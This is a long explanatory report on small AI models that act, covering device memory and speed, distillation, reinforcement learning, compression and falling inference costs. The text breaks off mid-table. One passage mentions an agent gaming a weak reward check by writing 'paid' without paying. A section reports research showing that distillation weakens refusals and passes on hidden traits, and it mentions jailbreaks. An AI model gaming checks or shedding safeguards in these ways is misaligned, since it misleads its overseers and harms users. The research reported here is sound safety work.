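# Cheap small AI models that act: how capable they may become by 2036 and what that means for governance

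## What is a small model that acts, and what does it run on?

On 4 December 2026 the Spanish company Multiverse Computing released Ash, a model that controls robot arms and runs on a palm-sized computer board. Menow's *Ash fait tourner une IA de robot sans cloud* reports that, by the company's own measurements, the model turns camera images and a written instruction into a new batch of movements about four times a second, without contacting a remote server for each one.

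Ash is a small AI model that acts. "Small" means that it runs on one device that a person or a small firm can buy, such as a laptop, a gaming computer or the board inside a robot. "Acts" means that its output goes to a program or a motor that carries it out, whereas a chatbot's answer goes to a reader, who may or may not act on it.

Most models that act have so far run in data centres. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from the chip maker NVIDIA, describes the typical case as a program that sends its requests to a large model in the cloud. The company running that model can log the requests, refuse some of them or close the account, but it can do none of this when someone runs a copy on their own computer. The size and speed of the models that private hardware can run therefore matter to governments as well as to buyers.

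### Weights, tokens and the agent loop

A model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed procedure for calculating with them. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model's outputs better fit the training examples. Running the trained model is called inference, and it takes far less computing power than training. A model is open-weight if its developer publishes the weights as a file that anyone can download, run and modify. Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and NVIDIA's Nemotron are families of open-weight models.

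Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. A model produces one token at a time, and each normally requires a new pass through the model's parameters. A dense model uses all of its parameters in every pass. A mixture-of-experts model has many interchangeable blocks, called experts, and a small routing component that picks a few of them for each token. NVIDIA recommends this design for robots and vehicles because it needs only as much computation as a much smaller model. The parameters used for a given token are called active parameters, and model names often include both the total and active counts. For example, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active.

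On its own, a model only turns an input into an output. To turn it into an agent, a developer writes a program that runs it in a loop. For example, the program might give the model an instruction to pay an invoice and a screenshot of a mailbox. The model outputs an action, such as a click at a certain point. The program performs the click, takes a new screenshot and gives it to the model. The loop repeats until the invoice is paid or somebody stops the run.

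*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* distinguishes two ways to decide the next step in the loop. In one, the model chooses which tool to use at each step. In the other, ordinary code fixes the order of the steps and calls a model only for the parts that need language. The second requires much less of the model, and NVIDIA's researchers argue that specialised small models could in principle fill every role in it.

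### Clicks and motor commands

Digital actions are clicks, keystrokes, commands typed into an operating system and tool calls. A tool call is a line of structured text that names a function, such as one that sends an email, and supplies its inputs, such as the address and message. The receiving software accepts only the exact format, so one misplaced bracket can make the call fail. A developer can reduce such errors by training a small model on the single format that the software expects.

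Delays usually matter little here. If an agent takes ten seconds to choose its next click, the web page will in most cases still be there.

A robot arm cannot wait long between actions, because the object in front of it may roll or somebody may reach across. The usual design for physical actions is the vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs numbers for the robot's motors. The motors need new numbers at least several times a second, and often much faster than the model can run. Developers therefore have the model output a batch of movements, which the robot carries out while the model works on the next batch. The robot model in Jetson AI Lab's *Cosmos3 Edge* outputs 32 actions per call.

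A model that fits on the device must also run fast enough. Multiverse also tried Ash on a Raspberry Pi 5, a hobbyist's computer, without an added AI chip, and each decision took 7.1 seconds, according to Menow. On a drone, the model also has to share the chip with other software. Manuel López Roldán of the chip company SiMa.ai said in CIOL's *SiMa.ai on Why Faster AI Is Not Enough for Autonomous Machines* that obstacle detection must take priority there over any higher-level reasoning.

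### How much memory a model needs

The first limit on what a device can run is memory, and a short formula gives it:

memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

To find how much memory a model's weights need, multiply the number of parameters by the bits per weight, then divide by 8 to convert bits into bytes. Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits each, so a model with 27 billion parameters needs 27 × 16 ÷ 8 = 54 GB, more than any gaming graphics card holds. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, which loses some accuracy. At 4 bits, the same model needs 27 × 4 ÷ 8 = 13.5 GB, which fits on a 16 GB card.

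Whittle 9B, from the British firm Literal Labs, is an example of extreme quantisation. Tech.eu's *Literal Labs makes large AI models nine times smaller with Whittle* (2026) gives 18.4 GB for the original, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B at 16 bits, and 2 GB for the Whittle version, excluding the parts that handle images. Each weight in Whittle is minus one, zero or one. Based on the two file sizes, Whittle uses about 1.7 bits per parameter. It runs on an iPhone without an internet connection, which the original cannot do. Literal Labs says the model keeps on average 97% of the original's performance across 19 benchmarks, though an average can hide a large loss on a particular task.

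The formula counts only the weights. While it runs, a model also stores intermediate results for everything it has read so far, and for an agent that has been working for an hour these can take up several gigabytes. Boards, phones and most laptops also have to fit the operating system into the same memory. When a model barely fits, whether it runs depends on the software. The robot model that Multiverse compressed to make Ash has 3.62 billion parameters, or 7.2 GB at 16 bits, and the board has 8 GB. EconoTimes' *Hugging Face blog reports smaller Ash robot models fit on board* (2026) states that the original model ran out of memory at full precision in Multiverse's tests, although another team had got it running on the same board with different software and settings.

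For a mixture-of-experts model, the formula counts all the parameters, active or not, because the router may select any expert for the next token. Some parameters can sometimes stay out of memory, however. HotHardware's *NVIDIA DGX Spark 64 GB Reduces Memory to Stem RAM Price Increases* describes an Alibaba model, Qwen 3.8 Flash Next, that reads a phrase dictionary of 51 billion "parameters" from the storage drive and keeps only its other 81 billion in memory.

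### How fast it runs

To produce one token, a dense model has to move all of its weights from memory to the processor. The arithmetic itself is quick, and the processor spends much of its time waiting for data. Electronic Design's *Mini SOM Brings LLMs to Robots and Drones* makes the same point about small boards: memory bandwidth, the number of gigabytes that the memory can deliver per second, is what usually limits the rate of tokens. For a dense model that serves one user, this sets a ceiling:

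tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the model in memory

NVIDIA's RTX 5090, its top gaming card, has 32 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 1,792 GB per second. With the 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, the ceiling is 1,792 ÷ 13.5, or about 133 tokens per second, and actual speeds are lower. Quantising a model to a quarter of the bits cuts the memory it needs to a quarter and, by the same rule, makes it up to four times as fast. Data centres get around the limit by serving many users at once, so that each read of the weights produces a token for every user, but a person running one agent on one card can't do that.

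Mixture-of-experts models are the main exception on private hardware, because the processor reads only their active parameters from memory for each token. NVIDIA's largest robot board, the Jetson AGX Thor, has a memory bandwidth of 273 GB per second. At 4 bits, the dense 27-billion-parameter model could generate at most 20 tokens per second on it. The calculated maximum for a model with 3 billion active parameters is about 180, even though its total size is slightly larger than the dense model's. HotHardware observed the same pattern on desktop machines with this type of memory, where mid-sized dense models ran slowly and mixture-of-experts models ran fast.

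Speculative decoding is another way around the rule. CIOL's *SiMa.ai Launches Palette 3.0 to Run More AI Models on One Chip* (2026) explains that a faster model or prediction mechanism proposes several tokens ahead, and the main model then checks them together. If the guesses are good, one pass through the weights yields several tokens. The vendor, SiMa.ai, measured a rise from 12 to 42 tokens per second for a 9-billion-parameter model in one configuration on its own chip, with power steady at about 7.5 watts.

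The speed rule is close to useless for robots. Le Fil Robotique's *VLA-HWBench* (2026) summarises tests of 18 open VLAs on two embedded computers. The slowest set-up took 82 times as long to respond as the fastest on one machine and 157 times as long on the other. The number of parameters explained at most 15% of that variation. How a model generates its movements mattered more. The models that kept pace produced long batches of movements in a few steps of flow matching, which starts from random numbers and refines them all together into movements. To know whether a robot model is fast enough, a buyer has to test it on the computer it will run on.

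A robot's model can also run on a separate computer. *What if robots didn't need all their AI onboard?* (Potts, 2026) presents Microsoft Research findings that moving inference off the robot can improve its success at tasks. Such a robot depends on a connection to the other computer, which may belong to the robot's owner.

### Three classes of device

The hardware falls roughly into embedded boards, phones and laptops, and gaming cards. In the table, the board's price comes from Notebookcheck, the laptop's from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX Spark devices are now officially on sale*, and the card's from Epoch AI, a research institute. The last column is calculated from the memory formula, assuming 4 bits per parameter and a quarter of the memory left free for everything else.

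| Class | Example | Price | Memory | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded board | NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano Super kit | $399 | 8 GB | about 12 billion parameters |
| Phone or laptop | Asus ProArt P14 laptop | $2,599 | 24 GB | about 36 billion |
| Single gaming card | NVIDIA RTX 5090 | under $2,500 (2025 price, without the computer around it) | 32 GB | about 48 billion |

The board in the first row ran Ash. With its cooling it measures 100 by 79 by 21 millimetres, according to SparkFun's *NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano Super Developer Kit*, and it cost $249 until NVIDIA raised its prices in the summer of 2026. *Jetson Orin Nano 2 doubles inference performance for robotics on the edge* (Demaitre, 2026) reports that the board's successor, the Orin Nano 2, will also have 8 GB of memory but about twice the speed, and that NVIDIA plans to sell it from the first half of 2027. Robot builders with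 more money can buy the Jetson AGX Thor kit, which has 128 GB of memory and is listed at $5,499 on Newegg's *NVIDIA Jetson AGX Thor Developer Kit* page.

Phones are at the bottom of the second class, and Whittle suggests that they could run models of about 9 billion parameters if the models are severely compressed. Laptops vary widely. The Asus in the table is the cheapest of a new series with an NVIDIA chip, and a version with 128 GB of memory costs up to $7,000. Compact desktop computers offer the same amount of memory for less, and HotHardware found one for $3,650. CGMagazine's *NVIDIA’s RTX Spark Desktops Are Finally Here* (2026) repeats NVIDIA's claim that machines of this type can run models of 120 billion parameters.

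The price of the gaming card is the least reliable number in the table. It dates from 2025, and higher memory prices have since made other AI hardware more expensive, so a buyer in late 2026 will probably pay more. Cheaper cards are good enough for many purposes. According to HotHardware, most of the popular models with around 30 billion parameters fit on cards with 16 GB of memory and run better there than on a desktop with four times as much.

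A dense model of 9 billion parameters takes up 4.5 GB at 4 bits and fits on all three kinds of device, but it runs fastest on the card. The board's memory delivers 102 GB per second, by NVIDIA's figures, which limits the model to about 23 tokens per second. A laptop with one of Intel's recent processors, at up to 154 GB per second, could reach 34, and the RTX 5090 could reach nearly 400. If an agent writes 300 tokens before each action, it could act at best every 13 seconds on the board, every 9 seconds on the laptop and more than once a second on the card.

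### Where "small" ends

Researchers define "small" differently. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* calls a model small if it fits on a common consumer device and answers one user's agent quickly enough to be practical. In 2025 the paper counted most models below 10 billion parameters as small. In *Small models, big threats* (2026), Puri, a researcher at the policy institute RAND, sets the limit for "low-compute" models at 30 billion parameters because quantisation increasingly lets models of that size run on low-cost hardware.

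The two numbers are closer than they seem, because models of both sizes run on consumer hardware. At 4 bits, 10 billion parameters take 5 GB and fit on the $399 board, while 30 billion take 15 GB and need a good laptop or a gaming card. Defining the limit by device, as NVIDIA does, has the advantage that the limit rises as memory grows or compression improves. This definition also includes some models that either parameter count would exclude, such as a 120-billion-parameter model on a compact desktop. In this report, a small model is one that runs on a single consumer device or embedded board, which in 2026 usually means fewer than about 30 billion parameters.

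## How is a small model trained to act?

Like a large model, a small one gets most of its knowledge from pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of text. Pre-training is the expensive part of training. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (Wani, Page and colleagues, 2026) estimates that pre-training Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on 36 trillion tokens would take one H100, an NVIDIA data-centre chip, about 1.26 million hours.

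After pre-training, the model can continue the text of a web page, but it is a poor agent. Although it was trained on text about invoices, it may write a tool call in the wrong format or keep clicking a button that does nothing. Developers correct this with further training. Much of it is distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher" model, which is usually larger. The student can also train on tasks where a program checks its results. To fit the model on its device, developers may delete some of its weights or store them with fewer bits, then train it again to recover lost performance.

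### Copying the teacher's probabilities

At each step a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Suppose an agent has filled in a form and must name the button to click. The teacher gives "Submit" 70%, "Save" 25% and "Cancel" 5%. An ordinary training example would contain only the word "Submit". In distillation with soft labels, the student gets all three numbers, which show that "Save" is a reasonable choice here and "Cancel" a bad one.

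Training works by reducing a number called the loss. For soft labels it is:

loss = −τ² × Σ p_T(a) × log p_S(a)

The sum runs over every token *a* in the vocabulary, and p_T and p_S are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give it. The temperature, τ, controls how much the unlikely tokens count. The developer divides both models' scores by τ before converting them into probabilities, so a temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even. At τ = 2, the teacher's 70, 25 and 5% become 54, 32 and 14%.

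Reducing this loss also reduces the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's:

KL(teacher ‖ student) = Σ p_T(a) × log(p_T(a) ÷ p_S(a))

The divergence is zero when the two models agree. A student might give "Submit" the correct 70% but swap the probabilities of the other two buttons, with "Save" at 5% and "Cancel" at 25%. Training on the word "Submit" alone would not distinguish this student from a perfect copy. But the divergence at τ = 1 is 0.32, so distillation corrects the mistake.

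Developers can use soft labels during pre-training too. To find out when that pays off, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. They fitted a formula to the results, which in simplified form is:

student's loss = teacher's loss + g × (A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β)^γ

The loss measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. N is the number of parameters in the student and D is the number of tokens it trains on, so the second term shrinks with a larger student or more text. The factor g depends on the teacher's loss and on how that compares with the loss the student would reach without a teacher. A, B and the exponents are constants. The formula matched the measured losses to within about 1%.

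According to Busbridge and colleagues, distillation is more efficient than ordinary pre-training only if the teacher already exists or has other uses, and only if the student's training budget stays below a threshold that rises with the student's size. With enough data, ordinary training always matches distillation, soonest for the smallest models. The result is hard to apply to today's agents because Qwen3-8B was trained on about 70 times as many tokens as the longest run in these experiments, and because a model that predicts text well does not necessarily finish tasks.

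### Written solutions and recorded actions

A developer who can't see the teacher's probabilities can still train the student on text the teacher generates. Any user receives that text, so the method also works on commercial models whose owners forbid it.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the best-known case. The Chinese company DeepSeek used its large reasoning model, R1, to generate 800,000 worked examples, then trained six smaller open-weight models on them with no other post-training. On the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, R1 solved 79.8% of the problems. The smaller model with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6%, the one with 7 billion solved 55.5% and the one with 1.5 billion solved 28.9%. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which did not write out long reasoning before answering, solved 9.3%.

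For an agent, each worked example is a recording of a whole task. It contains the instruction, the first screen, the teacher's reasoning and action, the next screen, and so on to the end. The student learns to produce the teacher's reasoning and action at every step. Before training, a developer can use a program to remove recordings in which the teacher failed. For a robot, the recordings usually come from people steering the arm.

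The computing cost of this method has a simple formula, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single calculations that a chip performs:

FLOP ≈ 2 × teacher's parameters × tokens + 6 × student's parameters × tokens

The first part of the formula covers the teacher writing the examples, and the second covers the student training on them. Wani and colleagues used the formula to estimate that distilling R1 into a model of 8 billion parameters takes about 622 H100-hours. They assumed 750 tokens per example, which is probably far too few, since R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning for each problem in one set of competition mathematics. If the examples were ten times as long, the formula would give about 6,200 hours. Wani and colleagues also call distillation over 2,000 times more efficient than training a model of the same size from scratch. That comparison is misleading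 because the student had already been pre-trained before distillation. Still, a firm that downloads a pre-trained open-weight model for free pays only for the distillation.

### On-policy distillation

A capable teacher's recordings rarely show how to recover from a mistake, such as opening the wrong invoice, because the teacher rarely makes one. A student that opens the wrong invoice sees a screen unlike those it trained on, so it is more likely to make another mistake. This weakness matters especially for agents because, as *SAGE-OPD* (2026) stresses, a mistake also changes every later screen, which doesn't happen when a model gives a single answer.

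A student that learns to recover from its mistakes can complete many more tasks. Suppose a task takes 30 steps, the student makes a mistake on 2% of steps, and no mistake can be undone. It completes 0.98³⁰, or 55%, of its tasks. If it learns to recover from half of its mistakes, it completes 74%, and if it recovers from nine in ten, it completes 94%.

On-policy distillation trains the student on its own attempts. The student works through a task and chooses every token itself. The teacher then calculates how likely it would have been to write each of those tokens at that point, and training lowers the probability of tokens that the teacher rates as unlikely. If the student has opened the wrong invoice, the teacher calculates its probabilities with that invoice open and gives a high probability to going back, so the student learns what to do after its own mistake.

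The penalty for each token is:

penalty = log p_S(token) − log p_T(token)

The average of this quantity over the student's attempts is the KL divergence with the two models swapped, known as reverse KL. While the forward KL in the soft-label loss trains the student to cover everything the teacher might do, reverse KL lets it settle on one thing the teacher would do, which is often enough for an agent that has to choose a single button.

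Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* gives an example of the scoring. A student model with 4 billion parameters treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as an arithmetic problem, although the ice would have melted. The teacher model penalized the words that began the wrong line of reasoning. It barely penalized the wrong final answer, because that answer followed from the earlier reasoning.

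On-policy distillation takes much less compute than reinforcement learning, in which a model learns only from whether its attempts succeed. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares the two, starting from the same 8-billion-parameter model, which had already trained on teachers' written solutions and scored 55.0% on the 2024 AIME. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. Thinking Machines Lab then used on-policy distillation to raise a similar model's score from 60% to 70%. It estimated that training on more written solutions would have taken 9 to 30 times as much compute, but it extrapolated that figure without running the training.

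These results are on mathematics, where an attempt is one long answer. *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that as an agent student's mistakes pile up over many turns, it reaches situations that are unfamiliar to the teacher too, and the teacher's scores become unreliable. The paper's remedy is to have the teacher take some of the turns during training. The teacher takes all of them at the start, its share falls smoothly to zero over the first 80% of the run, and the student works alone for the rest.

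The tests covered text-only household tasks, science experiments and online shopping, with a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model as the teacher. The table gives the average share of tasks completed across four test sets.

| Student's parameters | Before training | On-policy distillation | With some turns by the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 1.6% | 11.3% | 15.0% |
| 1.7 billion | 6.6% | 16.1% | 19.9% |
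| 4 billion | 17.1% | 21.1% | 25.4% |

All training ran on a single machine with eight data-centre GPUs. The teacher completed only 27.7% of the tasks. The 4-billion-parameter student came close to that but failed at three tasks out of four, and the smallest student succeeded at little more than half the teacher's rate.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can train a small model without a teacher model, using an environment that checks whether each attempt succeeded. For a software agent, the environment might be a copy of an accounting program. The agent tries to pay an invoice, and a script then checks whether the program's records contain one payment of the right amount to the right supplier. The script returns 1 if they do and 0 if they don't, the environment resets, and the agent tries again.

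A common algorithm, GRPO, has the model attempt each task several times and compares the attempts with one another:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two attempts out of eight succeed, each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. Training makes the successful sequences of actions more likely and the failed ones less likely. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from them. This is a particular problem for small models, which fail more often. Before training its vision-language models with reinforcement learning, Alibaba had an advanced model attempt each task involving images 16 times and discarded the tasks it never solved, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025).

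The reward also carries little information. A 0 after 40 steps, for example, doesn't show which step was wrong. That explains much of the difference in cost between this method and on-policy distillation, which scores every token.

Reinforcement learning can be hard to make work on small models, as DeepSeek found. In its early trials with a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion mixture-of-experts model, the method brought no meaningful gain on AIME problems, and the models tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. It worked on a 32-billion model, which reached 47.0% after more than 10,000 training steps, compared with 72.6% for the distilled model of the same size. It also worked in a later run on a different 7-billion model, already specialised in mathematics, which reached 22.3%. The advantage of distillation varies between developers. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) cites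 results from the French company Mistral in which a distilled 24-billion model beat its counterpart by less than two points, 60.7 to 58.9.

Rewards can still teach things that imitation can't. *ATOD* (2026) describes the aim as transferring the teacher's skill while leaving the student free to find its own improvements. The Qwen3 results give some reason for caution. Reinforcement learning left the share of AIME problems that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts at 90.0%, while on-policy distillation raised it to 93.3%. In that experiment, reinforcement learning made the model more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve.

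The checking script must also be hard to fool. If it only looks for the word "paid" next to the invoice, an agent may learn to enter that word without sending any money. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that fixed rules, or a language model that compares the output with a known answer, resisted such tricks well. Neither works for tasks without a clear right answer, such as writing a tactful reply to a customer.

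By 2026, large developers were combining the two methods. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) explains that skills learned in one round of reinforcement learning tend to fade in the next. Developers therefore train a separate expert model for each field, such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks, then use on-policy distillation to merge them into one student model. The experts are usually the same size as the student. NVIDIA used more than ten of them for Nemotron 3 Ultra, its largest model.

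### Pruning, quantisation and repair

Instead of training a small model from scratch, a developer can prune a large one. The developer runs sample text through the large model, measures how much the output changes without a given layer or expert, and deletes those that make the least difference. Deleting a quarter of the layers of a 12-billion-parameter model leaves roughly 9 billion parameters.

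The remaining layers were trained together with the removed ones, so the pruned model makes more mistakes. The developer repairs it with further training, often using the original model as the teacher and the soft-label loss described above. The two models share a vocabulary and most of their weights, so the student starts close to its teacher. NVIDIA makes its Minitron models this way, and Busbridge and colleagues list them among the families in which distillation gave better results than ordinary pre-training.

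Quantisation keeps all the weights but rounds them. With 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 values, and a small group of weights shares a scale that sets the distance between these values. If the largest weight in a group is 0.7, the values can be 0.1 apart, and a weight of 0.23 is rounded to 0.2. If one weight in the group is 3.5, the values have to be 0.5 apart, and the 0.23 is rounded to zero. A few unusually large weights can therefore cause most of the rounding error.

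Training can also correct for rounding errors. The developer keeps a precise copy of the weights, runs the model with the rounded ones, and applies the corrections to the precise copy. The weights gradually move to values that still work after rounding. At 4 bits, developers often skip this step because rounding reduces performance only slightly. With only three possible values per weight, as in Whittle, rounding alone usually ruins the model, so the model needs extensive retraining.

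Small losses matter more for an agent than for a chatbot. In the 30-step task above, where no mistake can be undone, raising the error rate from 2% to 3% per step lowers the completion rate from 55% to 40%. A compressed model that keeps 97% of its average benchmark score may therefore lose much more than 3% of its ability to finish long tasks.

### Where copying fails

Busbridge and colleagues observed that as the teacher improved, the student eventually got worse, because it could no longer imitate the teacher's more complex predictions. They call this the capacity gap.

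On-policy distillation can fail even when the teacher is only slightly better than the student. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had improved through reinforcement learning and trained it with a 7-billion-parameter teacher that scored slightly higher. The student lost everything it had gained, as it did when the teacher was its own earlier, weaker version. The 7-billion model came from the same training recipe as that earlier version, and the two gave the highest probabilities to nearly the same tokens on the student's attempts. Teachers that had themselves learned something new through reinforcement learning produced large gains. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the best teacher for a 1.7-billion-parameter model was neither the strongest nor the easiest to imitate.

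The gains can also be very small. In *SEAD*, Lee, Cheng and colleagues (2026) distilled a 32-billion-parameter teacher into a 7-billion-parameter student on 32 H100 chips. The student's average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 58.2 to 59.2, while the teacher scored 75.4. They argue that a teacher's scores are noise when the student's attempt makes no sense, and that training should therefore go from easy problems to hard ones. Their complete method, which also varies the loss from token to token and over the course of training, reached 64.0. It reached 63.7 without the ordering by difficulty, so most of the gain came from varying the loss.

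Models trained on a teacher's text may also copy its style and confidence but not its accuracy, according to a 2023 finding cited by Thinking Machines Lab. Something similar happened to agents in the household, science and shopping tests. When the teacher took a fixed share of the turns throughout training, raising that share improved the students' scores for partial progress, but they finished fewer tasks. Li, Zheng and colleagues think these students never learned to recover without help.

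Sometimes a student benefits from copying its teacher's style. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) reports that a teacher with extra reinforcement learning improved its student even on a set of training problems that the teacher always got wrong. The student was evidently learning a way of working rather than a set of answers. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) examined models that learn from a copy of themselves with access to extra information, such as the solution. When the copy reasoned at length before answering, the student began to do so as well, even with its reasoning mode turned off, and its responses became 2.7 to 5.8 times as long. Higher scores gained through longer responses mean slower actions on small hardware. The $399 board needs at least 13 seconds to write 300 tokens with a 9-billion-parameter model, so at four times the length each action would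 take nearly a minute.

Skills carry over only partly to unfamiliar tasks. The distilled household agents with 0.6 billion parameters completed 19.4% of tasks in rooms they had not seen in training, compared with 27.1% in familiar ones. The agents with 4 billion parameters lost only two points. This was an easy test of transfer, since only the layouts and combinations of objects were new. The experiments also did not cover screenshots, real code or a teacher from another model family. The models distilled from R1 had a clearer weakness. The smallest beat GPT-4o by almost 20 points on the AIME but trailed it by 16 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that require more factual knowledge.

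### Does the teacher's safety training carry over?

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but distillation does not reliably pass this behaviour on, and it can weaken refusals the student had already learned. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026), students from several model families trained only on a teacher's answers to harmless instructions. They became more useful but also more willing to comply with harmful requests. The prompt template, the fixed text that marks where the user's message begins and ends, made the effect stronger. The experiments used LoRA, which saves computing power by training only a small set of added weights. The researchers expect full training to have a similar effect but do not know how large it would be.

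*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) used OpenAI's o1-mini as a teacher to make student models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, but the students became less safe. Jailbreaks worked on the teacher in 3.1% of cases, and one of the paper's several proposed explanations is that distillation may have magnified this small flaw.

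Unwanted traits, however, can spread unnoticed. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) describes earlier work on "subliminal learning", in which student models acquired traits of an altered teacher from training text unrelated to those traits. A developer who removes every harmful example from the teacher's output may therefore still pass on a harmful tendency.

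These studies are mainly about what models write. They leave open whether a distilled agent would refuse to carry out a harmful action, such as deleting a stranger's files.

Some of a commercial model's safety comes from outside its weights, for example from a separate filter that checks requests and answers. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that under jailbreak attacks, 85.9% of R1's responses were unsafe without such a filter and 4.3% with it. Distillation copies the model's behaviour but not the filter, so whoever runs the student has to add a new one.

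## How fast is it getting cheaper to run a model of a given ability?

Users either pay a company by the token to run a model or buy and power their own hardware. Researchers agree that companies now charge much less for a given level of ability than before, but their estimates of the annual fall range from about 40% to a factor of 900. They measured different prices over different periods, and some ignored how many tokens a model needs to finish a task. All of them used companies' prices, and only part of the fall in those prices reaches someone who runs a model at home.

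### The cheapest token at a fixed score

Epoch AI used 21 milestones, each the score of a well-known model on a benchmark. For each milestone, it found the cheapest model that had reached at least that score by each later date. One milestone is GPT-4's 33% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. In March 2023, a model with that score cost $37.50 per million tokens. The price fell to $15 in November 2023 with GPT-4 Turbo, to 50 cents in March 2024 with Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, and to 12 cents in December 2024 with Phi 4, a Microsoft model small enough to run on a gaming graphics card.

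Epoch fits a trend to these prices and reports that they fall by a factor of 40 a year, so each year's price is one-fortieth of the previous year's. Using only the first and last prices gives a smaller factor of 27, because the trend line starts above the first price and ends below the last. Across all the milestones, the factor ranges from 9 to 900 a year. The median, calculated here from Epoch's fitted prices, is about 47.

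The highest rate comes from GPT-4o's score on the same science questions. The lowest price for that score fell from $7.50 in May 2024 to 12 cents in December, a factor of just over 60 in seven months. Extending that trend to a full year gives the factor of 900. By the same calculation, all five milestones from 2024 have rates of about 180 or more, while 11 of the 16 earlier ones have rates below 50. Prices may have fallen faster from 2024 on, but a short series can also exaggerate the rate, and Epoch warns that the fastest falls may not persist. The results also depend heavily on Phi 4, a small model with high test scores for its price, which supplies the final price in nine of the 21 series.

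### The cost of a whole test

A low price per token doesn't help much if the model writes ten times as many tokens. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore priced whole tests. They multiplied the number of tokens that each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price that any provider charged at the time, using archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Then they fitted this equation:

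log(cost of the test) = β₀ + β₁ × performance + β₂ × time

The coefficient β₂ gives the yearly change in cost at constant performance. The main results leave out any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one, since buyers have little reason to choose it.

| Benchmark | Annual fall in cost | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 |
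| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (faults in real software) | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32.2 |

The software benchmark is the closest of the three to an agent's work, but it has the weakest data, with only 13 price points. An interval that starts below 1 means the cost may not have fallen at all.

Gundlach and colleagues say their rates are lower than Epoch's because they counted the extra tokens that reasoning models write, used data that start later, and had almost ten times as many models per benchmark. Like Epoch, they found that the rate depends on the level of ability. On GPQA Diamond, the cost fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest range of scores but only 1.7 for the lowest, so abilities that are already cheap seem to get cheaper more slowly.

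Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model held the record rose by 3 to 18 times a year. Both trends can hold at once. If tokens become ten times cheaper but a slightly higher score takes 100 times as many of them, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. Cottier (2025) points out in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that thorough safety testing of the newest models costs millions of dollars a year, and that many people can afford the same abilities soon afterwards. Anyone who wants to know in advance what cheap models will be able to do therefore has to pay for the tests while the ability is still expensive.

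### An index of the whole market

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, applied a method that economists use for computers, whose quality also changes quickly. Zhu estimated each model's ability from its scores on up to 64 benchmarks and then fitted the posted prices to this equation:

log(price per token) = α + β × ability + effect of the month

The month effects measure how the price changes when ability stays the same. That price fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Providers rarely cut the price of a model already on sale, and an index that tracks individual models fell by only 7% a year. The average posted price rose slightly. Buyers gained because new models were more capable and cost about the same as the ones they replaced.

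The index fell in steps. Half of the total fall happened in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and the two smallest versions of GPT-5 entered the data, and the index did not fall from January to July 2026. The result also depends on how ability is measured. Six of the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones showed signs that some models had seen the questions in training. Without those six, the estimated annual fall is 29%, and the interval around that estimate includes a rise.

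Zhu's rate is low partly because the index gives every model equal weight, including expensive ones that few people use. For 56 models with usage data from 2025, the price at constant ability fell by a factor of about 7 a year when each model counted equally and more than 20 when Zhu weighted them by usage. But averaging doesn't explain the whole difference from Epoch. Zhu also tracked the price of the cheapest model above the median ability of January 2025, which is close to Epoch's method, and that price fell by only 37% a year. Epoch's series end in early 2025, about when Zhu's begins, so the steepest part of the fall may have been over by then.

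### The same job at three rates

Suppose a job costs $1,000 today. The table carries it forward three years at round versions of the three rates.

| Source and annual fall | Cost after three years | Question the rate fits |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 50 times | $0.008 | How cheap will tokens be from the cheapest model that matches today's score? |
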